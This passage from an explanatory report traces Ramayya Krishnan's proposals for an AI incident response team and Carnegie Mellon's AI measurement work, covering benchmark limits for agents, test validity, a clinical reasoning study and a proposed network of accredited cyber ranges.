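Krishnan expected new flaws to appear even in systems that had passed every check, so his last request was for the response team ALRT. NAIAC recommended the team a month later, with much the same tasks. In his written answers, Krishnan added that the team would investigate the causes of failures so that developers could update their models.

He also modeled ALRT on CERT, which the government set up after the Morris worm spread across the early internet in 1988. ALRT would need experts who understood the places where people use AI, such as hospitals. He told Cantwell that ALRT could track unlabeled deepfakes.

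Like NAIAC's version, the plan did not require companies to report failures. The comparison with CERT is also imperfect. A software company can often fix a security hole with a patch, but if the sepsis tool misses cases in older patients, the developer may need to get new data, then retrain and retest it.

To get the team running quickly, Krishnan wanted Congress to use existing federally funded research centres. In his spoken testimony he named MITRE, a non-profit that runs several of them, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), the home of the original CERT. That experience made the SEI a natural candidate, but his recommendation could also bring federal work to his own university. He did not mention the connection in his written testimony or his opening statement.

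At the hearing, Krishnan told Cantwell that he led the committee's AI Futures working group, and that it had been focusing on this "trust infrastructure". This means he was leading the group by September 2023, seven months before the date given in the committee's documents. His answer is the strongest evidence that he helped bring the ALRT proposal to the committee, although it does not show who drafted NAIAC's recommendation.

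### What the Software Engineering Institute built

Congress did not create ALRT, but on 28 November 2023 the Software Engineering Institute (2023) announced its own AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) to analyse and respond to threats and security incidents involving AI, and to research ways of dealing with them. The team worked with sponsors in the Defense and Homeland Security departments, according to Federal News Network's *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question*.

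The timing makes it hard to credit Krishnan's testimony with the creation of the AI security incident response team. SEI researchers had already concluded in the summer of 2023 that such a team was urgently needed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. Krishnan may have been describing an idea that was circulating at Carnegie Mellon.

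AISIRT has since taken on part of the coordinating role that he wanted for ALRT. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting platform that SEI staff helped to develop. Anyone can fill in a form about an AI flaw or incident. The platform turns it into a standard, machine-readable report, which the user can send to a developer, a government agency, an incident database or the SEI. At the SEI, staff from AISIRT and the CERT Coordination Center review the report and alert the affected companies if they think it is justified.

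The main benefit is that a reviewer can look across products. If the fault in the sepsis tool came from a model that other vendors also used, those vendors might not hear about a report sent to only one of them. But FLARE-AI relies on voluntary reports, and AISIRT focuses on security. Krishnan wanted Congress to set up a broader team that would also test models and handle failures that involve no attacker.

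The federal government has built something narrower. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told the Treasury Secretary to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with other agencies. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), companies take part voluntarily, and the purpose is to coordinate how they find, confirm and fix software vulnerabilities. The White House announced the resulting programme, Gold Eagle, on 14 July, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*. Like ALRT, it connects companies with security agencies. But a sepsis tool's poor performance for some patients is not a software vulnerability in the usual sense, so it would fall outside the programme's stated purpose.

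Geller reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that cybersecurity experts called the government's promises for Gold Eagle overblown, though they thought it could help organisations decide what to fix first. The White House later left the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, out of a separate AI task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (2026), also by Geller, quotes experts who said the group could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators without CISA.

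## Measuring AI systems at Carnegie Mellon, 2023 to 2026

The audits Krishnan proposed to the Senate depended on standards that mostly did not exist yet. He now works on this problem as research director of the AI Measurement Science and Engineering Cooperative Research Center (AIMSEC), which Carnegie Mellon runs with NIST funding. The center specializes in measurement science, the study of whether a test measures what its designers intend, how consistently, and with what uncertainty.

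### How the work with NIST grew

Before the university had the grant, the Responsible AI Initiative at the Block Center, which Krishnan then led, held a workshop with NIST in 2023 on putting the AI RMF into practice. *CMU Artificial Intelligence Experts Brief Policymakers* (Hartle, Henninger and Kerwin) lists three Carnegie Mellon professors among the organisers (Rayid Ghani, Jodi Forlizzi and Hoda Heidari) but not Krishnan. The same year, the Block Center agreed to help Pennsylvania's government use generative AI responsibly, mainly by having faculty advise the state's new Generative AI Governance Board.

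In 2024 Carnegie Mellon joined NIST's AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of more than 200 organisations. Krishnan welcomed the consortium as a place where researchers and practitioners could work together on safe AI, according to the university's *CMU Advances Trustworthy AI as Part of AI Safety Institute Consortium*.

On 24 September 2024, NIST awarded Carnegie Mellon $6 million to set up AIMSEC, a centre that would develop metrics, tools and test procedures for whole AI systems as well as for the models inside them. The university housed it at Heinz College, where Krishnan was still dean, and named him lead research coordinator.

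Krishnan was still a member of NAIAC, which had recommended in May 2024 that the government fund measurement research through NIST and other agencies. NIST made the award through its Measurement Science and Engineering Research Grant Program, and neither announcement mentions the committee. The grant came after the recommendation and is consistent with it, but that doesn't show that the recommendation led to the grant.

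### Four phases of evaluation

AIMSEC's *Our Approach* divides an evaluation into system scoping, model testing, red teaming and field testing. The centre defines each phase in a single sentence, so the sepsis-warning tool again helps to illustrate them.

**System scoping** starts from the project's goals, the available data and the setting. It produces a description of the tool's purpose and what it must achieve, such as catching 80% of cases with no more than five false alerts per shift. This mostly corresponds to mapping in the AI RMF. Scoping can miss whatever the participants don't know. If no night nurse takes part, the team may choose a limit on alerts that only works with daytime staffing.

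**Model testing** runs the model on existing records to measure its error rates, which help the team decide whether to continue. It is cheap and puts no patient at risk. But the records also reflect what doctors did. If a doctor gave a patient antibiotics early and sepsis never developed, a sensible warning will look like a false alarm.

In **red teaming**, technical and medical experts look for weaknesses in the tool. They might give it records with missing blood tests, or records of patients whose chronic illness looks like sepsis. This produces a list of failures and the conditions that cause them. The list can't show how often the tool fails, because the experts seek out difficult cases instead of sampling ordinary patients. It may also be short only because they ran out of time.

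**Field testing** means using the tool on a ward, first in a pilot and then in a wider trial. This is the only stage at which the hospital can learn whether nurses act on the alerts and whether patients get treatment sooner. But field tests are slow and expensive, and they can easily miss rare harms. If the tool causes a serious error once in every 5,000 patients, there is about an 82% chance that a pilot with 1,000 patients will include no such errors.

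AIMSEC also wants to start testing earlier, which engineers call "shifting left" because project timelines run from left to right. If testers join early, the developer can produce evidence along with the model and update the evidence after each change, so it goes out of date more slowly than a single audit. The model validation reports that Krishnan proposed in 2023 would then take less work to write and renew. The developer would also have more control over which evidence exists, so an independent auditor would still need to run some of its own tests.

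### Why benchmarks work badly for agents

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. It suits a model that answers one question at a time better than it suits an AI agent, because an agent pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings.

On 14 October 2025, Carnegie Mellon, the Brookings Institution and the University of California, Berkeley held a workshop on this problem for more than 40 experts from government, universities, companies and civil society. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) summarised the workshop in April 2026. Krishnan is the second of six authors, but the brief reports the themes of a group discussion, so it is weak evidence of which ideas were his.

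The participants had no agreed definition of an agent. Some definitions require tool use, others the ability to perceive, plan and act, and others continual learning. The brief recommends treating agency as a matter of degree and asking what a system can do and how it might fail. This is sensible for policy because a definition based on the agents of 2025 could soon exclude the most important systems.

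The brief's main criticism is that a single accuracy score doesn't show how much an agent's behaviour varies from one run to the next. It compares the field to aviation in the Wright brothers' era, with impressive demonstrations that fall well short of dependable service. Agents have improved quickly since the workshop, but the variation still needs to be measured, even with better average scores.

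An agent's performance also depends heavily on where people use it. One that books travel well on a test website may struggle with a company's approval rules, or with an employee who changes plans halfway through. The brief therefore calls for pilots, red teaming and monitored trials with real users, followed by continued monitoring. If benchmark scores do not predict how an agent performs in use, they are also a poor basis for certifying it.

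Other problems also affect ordinary language models but are worse with agents. Test questions can end up in a model's training data, so that a high score reflects memorization. Developers who compete on a benchmark may tune their systems to it without making them more useful. They can also often raise a score by letting the system generate more text or use more computing power, so buyers learn little from a score reported without the cost of achieving it.

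### Two agents with the same score

Suppose that two agents each score 90% on a single run of a benchmark of 100 office tasks. Agent A always completes the same 90 tasks and fails the other ten. Agent B has a 90% chance of completing any task on any attempt. Only repeated runs would show this difference, because the tasks that B fails would vary from run to run.

| Independent runs | Tasks that A completes every time | Tasks that B completes every time |
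|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 81% |
| 5 | 90% | 59% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% |

B's figures are 0.9 raised to the number of runs, which is about 0.35 for ten runs. Likewise, if a job has ten steps and B has a 90% chance of getting each one right, B will finish the job without an error about 35% of the time.

The ranking reverses if a task counts as completed when the system succeeds at least once in ten runs. A then completes 90% of the tasks, and B completes practically all of them. Reporting the best of several attempts would therefore make B look better than A, and reporting the worst would make B look much worse.

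Neither agent is better for every buyer. A company can give the ten tasks that A fails to a human if it knows which ones they are. B's failures are unpredictable, but the company can run B again if somebody can easily check the result, as with software that has good tests. Running B again doesn't help if it has already paid the wrong supplier.

Real agents usually fall somewhere between the two, because the same misunderstanding tends to cause the same failure again. An evaluator has to run each task several times to find out where an agent falls, which is one reason evaluation is so expensive.

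In a 2025 paper listed in AIMSEC's *Publications*, Krishnan, his Heinz College colleague Rema Padman and others had already evaluated how consistent language models are over a series of interactions.

### What makes a test valid

The brief recommends borrowing methods from psychology, medicine and political science, which have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly. It names three kinds of validity. Suppose that a shop wants to test an agent that handles refunds:

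- *Construct validity* means that the test measures the intended concept. If the shop wants to know whether the agent applies its refund policy fairly, a quiz on the wording of the policy is the wrong test.
- *Content validity* means that the test covers the whole of that concept. A test with only simple returns leaves out damaged goods, missing receipts and fraud.
- *Predictive validity* means that the results forecast performance in use. The shop would have to compare test scores with what the agent later did for real customers.

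Regulators and buyers need predictive validity most, but it is the hardest kind of validity to establish before deployment because the evidence for it comes from deployment.

Keller, Steed and Bergman of CAISI, NIST's testing centre, describe similar gaps in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*. They point out that people often claim a model is good at mathematical reasoning when a benchmark has shown only that it answers maths problems accurately. Some reports of results leave out error bars, and many evaluations have no human baseline. The researchers also ask which methods can distinguish average reliability from the best or worst case, which is the difference between agents A and B.

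Some of the problems raised at the workshop have no ready solution in older fields. Automatic tests of agents often use simulated people, and the brief calls current simulations poor proxies for real ones. Agents that remember their users may behave differently for each of them, so one score cannot describe their behavior for everyone. Errors can build up over a task that lasts days, while most benchmarks last minutes or hours. An agent that is safe alone may cause trouble when it interacts with other companies' agents.

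Security is difficult for a similar reason. An agent consists of a model, the software around it, its tools and its connections to other systems. Even if the model passes a safety test, the agent can fail when an attacker targets another part. The brief leaves open whether strong protection in one part can make up for weakness in another.

### A study of clinical reasoning

Krishnan and Padman also helped test an AI system on hospital data, with researchers from Cornell and Indiana University. *Closing Reasoning Gaps in Clinical Agents with Differential Reasoning Learning* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to improve both the reasoning and the answers of small language models. Through AIMSEC, NIST paid for part of Krishnan and Padman's work.

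The method begins with a case for which the researchers have a good explanation, such as a doctor's reasoning. A larger model turns that explanation into a diagram of facts, possible diagnoses and actions, and does the same with the small model's reasoning. It then compares the two diagrams to find missing items, invented items and faulty links, and writes short pieces of advice based on the differences. For example, if the small model's reasoning left out the fact that an elderly patient who had fallen lived alone, the advice might be to check social support before deciding on discharge. When a new case arrives, the system finds the most relevant advice and adds it to the small model's instructions.

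In the hardest test, the model had to predict from a large urban emergency department's notes whether a patient would return within nine days and need admission. The researchers used 218 visits that led to such a return and 218 that did not. The small model Qwen3-8B was right 56.97% of the time without the advice and 81.28% with it. On two sets of medical exam questions, the same model gained only two percentage points.

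The 24-point gain overstates what the new method contributed. When the researchers instead showed the model three worked examples from the same training data, it reached 77.80%. Most of the improvement therefore came with any kind of guidance from similar cases, and the method's best result was about 3.5 points better than the best result with examples. The paper's description of its data gives separate training and test sets for the exam questions but not for the hospital cases, so it is hard to rule out that the model received advice drawn from the same cases it was tested on.

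Half of the patients in the test had returned and needed admission, a much higher share than a hospital would normally see. Suppose that only 20 of 1,000 patients will return and need admission, and that the system is right 81% of the time both for them and for the other 980. It would identify 16 of the 20 but also wrongly flag 186 of the others. A field test would help a hospital decide whether that was useful.

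Three clinicians reviewed the reasoning and generally thought the advice brought it closer to clinical judgement. They also found mistakes, including a case where the system criticised the small model for failing to make a prediction it had made correctly. The authors acknowledge that the larger model's errors can end up in the advice.

In August 2026, AIMSEC reported that the method helped smaller models reach up to 86% of a large model's performance on clinical tasks. It said the method could make such tools more accessible to small and rural hospitals. The 86% is a comparison between models, not an accuracy rate. The argument about cost is reasonable, but results from a large urban department don't show how well the system would work in a rural one.

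### A shared test environment and a network of cyber ranges

On 28 September 2026 the centre introduced MARS, the Model-Agnostic Rigorous Sandbox, an open-source environment for testing AI systems. A sandbox keeps the system under test away from real computers and data, and "model-agnostic" means the software is designed to work with models from different developers. Shared software can help researchers compare results, because two teams can get different scores from the same agent if one allows it more time or better tools. If both teams use the same open environment and publish their settings, other researchers can repeat the test, though they would still have to choose tasks that measure the right thing.

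Krishnan made a more ambitious proposal on 7 October, in a policy memo with Eric Heim and Vyas Sekar. They want a national network of cyber ranges, which are isolated copies of computer networks where people can test software and practise defence without endangering real systems. Separate organisations would run the sites, but each site would have to be accredited and follow shared rules. The network would also help organisations that cannot afford their own testing.

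Verified findings would go to two existing channels, Gold Eagle and VINCE. Gold Eagle is the federal programme for coordinating the repair of software vulnerabilities. It connects open-source maintainers with critical infrastructure operators, according to SecurityWeek's *White House Launches AI-Driven 'Gold Eagle' Vulnerability Coordination Initiative*. VINCE is the platform the CERT Coordination Center uses to handle vulnerability reports with the affected companies.

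Verification is probably the most useful part of the plan. A water company with two IT staff can't investigate hundreds of possible flaws, but it can act on a few that a test site has reproduced. Accreditation would give the company a reason to trust a site it had never dealt with, as long as the accrediting body was independent and checked the sites regularly.

The network would do some of what Krishnan wanted from ALRT, the response team he proposed in 2023, but it would find problems through testing instead of waiting for reports. It is also narrower, covering only security. As with ALRT, part of the work would go through Krishnan's own university, which runs the CERT Coordination Center.

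### Who pays the evaluators, and who chooses the tests

Field tests and specialist benchmarks are expensive and have to be repeated when a system changes. Tabassi and colleagues doubt that grants alone can support the outside evaluators and auditors that agents will need. They call for research and experiments on other sources of funding but do not choose one.

Each obvious way to fund evaluation has a drawback. If developers pay, evaluators have a reason to please them. Customers could pay, but small hospitals and local governments may not be able to afford it. Public money avoids both problems but depends on annual budgets, and AIMSEC began with a federal grant. The cyber range memo deals with the cost for small organisations, but only for security testing.

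The brief also calls for credible, independent assessments of safety. Such assessments are harder to make when the people who know most about agents work for the companies that sell them. On 22 and 23 October 2026, AIMSEC and Microsoft Research held a workshop to define shared standards for evaluating and governing agents. It was planned for 120 people from companies, universities, government and civil society. Microsoft can contribute practical knowledge that a university lacks, but it also sells agents and has an interest in which tests become standard. Zico Kolter, one of the centre's affiliated professors, was on OpenAI's board in 2025. Both ties are good reasons for AIMSEC to publish its methods and let outsiders repeat the tests, though neither shows that its work is biased.

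### Could a focus on measurement delay binding rules?

If lawmakers wait for good measurements before they regulate, companies may deploy agents for years under voluntary guidance. In 2023, Janet Haven and the three other NAIAC members who wanted a stronger first report raised a related concern about voluntary guidance, and that concern applies to any plan that puts measurement first.

Krishnan appeared on a panel in May 2026 with Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's work on AI standards policy. Dunietz said the standards community had "barely got our hands around" how to evaluate older predictive systems, even as companies were adopting agents, according to GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026). His remark suggests that a law that waited for finished standards would arrive late, though he was not calling for legislation.

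The workshop's organisers reply in Brookings' *Agentic AI Evaluation* that accountability, liability and oversight all depend on a reliable way to find out what a system can do. This is a strong argument about rules on performance, because if a law required agents to be "reliable" without saying how to test them, each company could choose a test that its product passed.

It is weaker for other kinds of rules. Before anyone agrees on how to measure reliability, a legislature can require companies to report serious incidents, keep records of what their agents do, and open those records to inspectors. Courts also don't need a benchmark score to decide whether a company was careless. The reporting and record-keeping duties would help the researchers too, since they need data from real use to find out whether their tests predict anything.

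In 2023 Krishnan asked Congress to require audits even though NIST still had to write the standards for them, and he has not argued that rules should wait. The 2026 brief treats the records that agents should keep as a subject for research, including how much detail auditors need and how to avoid overwhelming them. A regulator could start with a simple requirement, such as a log of every payment an agent makes and every file it deletes, and add to it as that research progresses.
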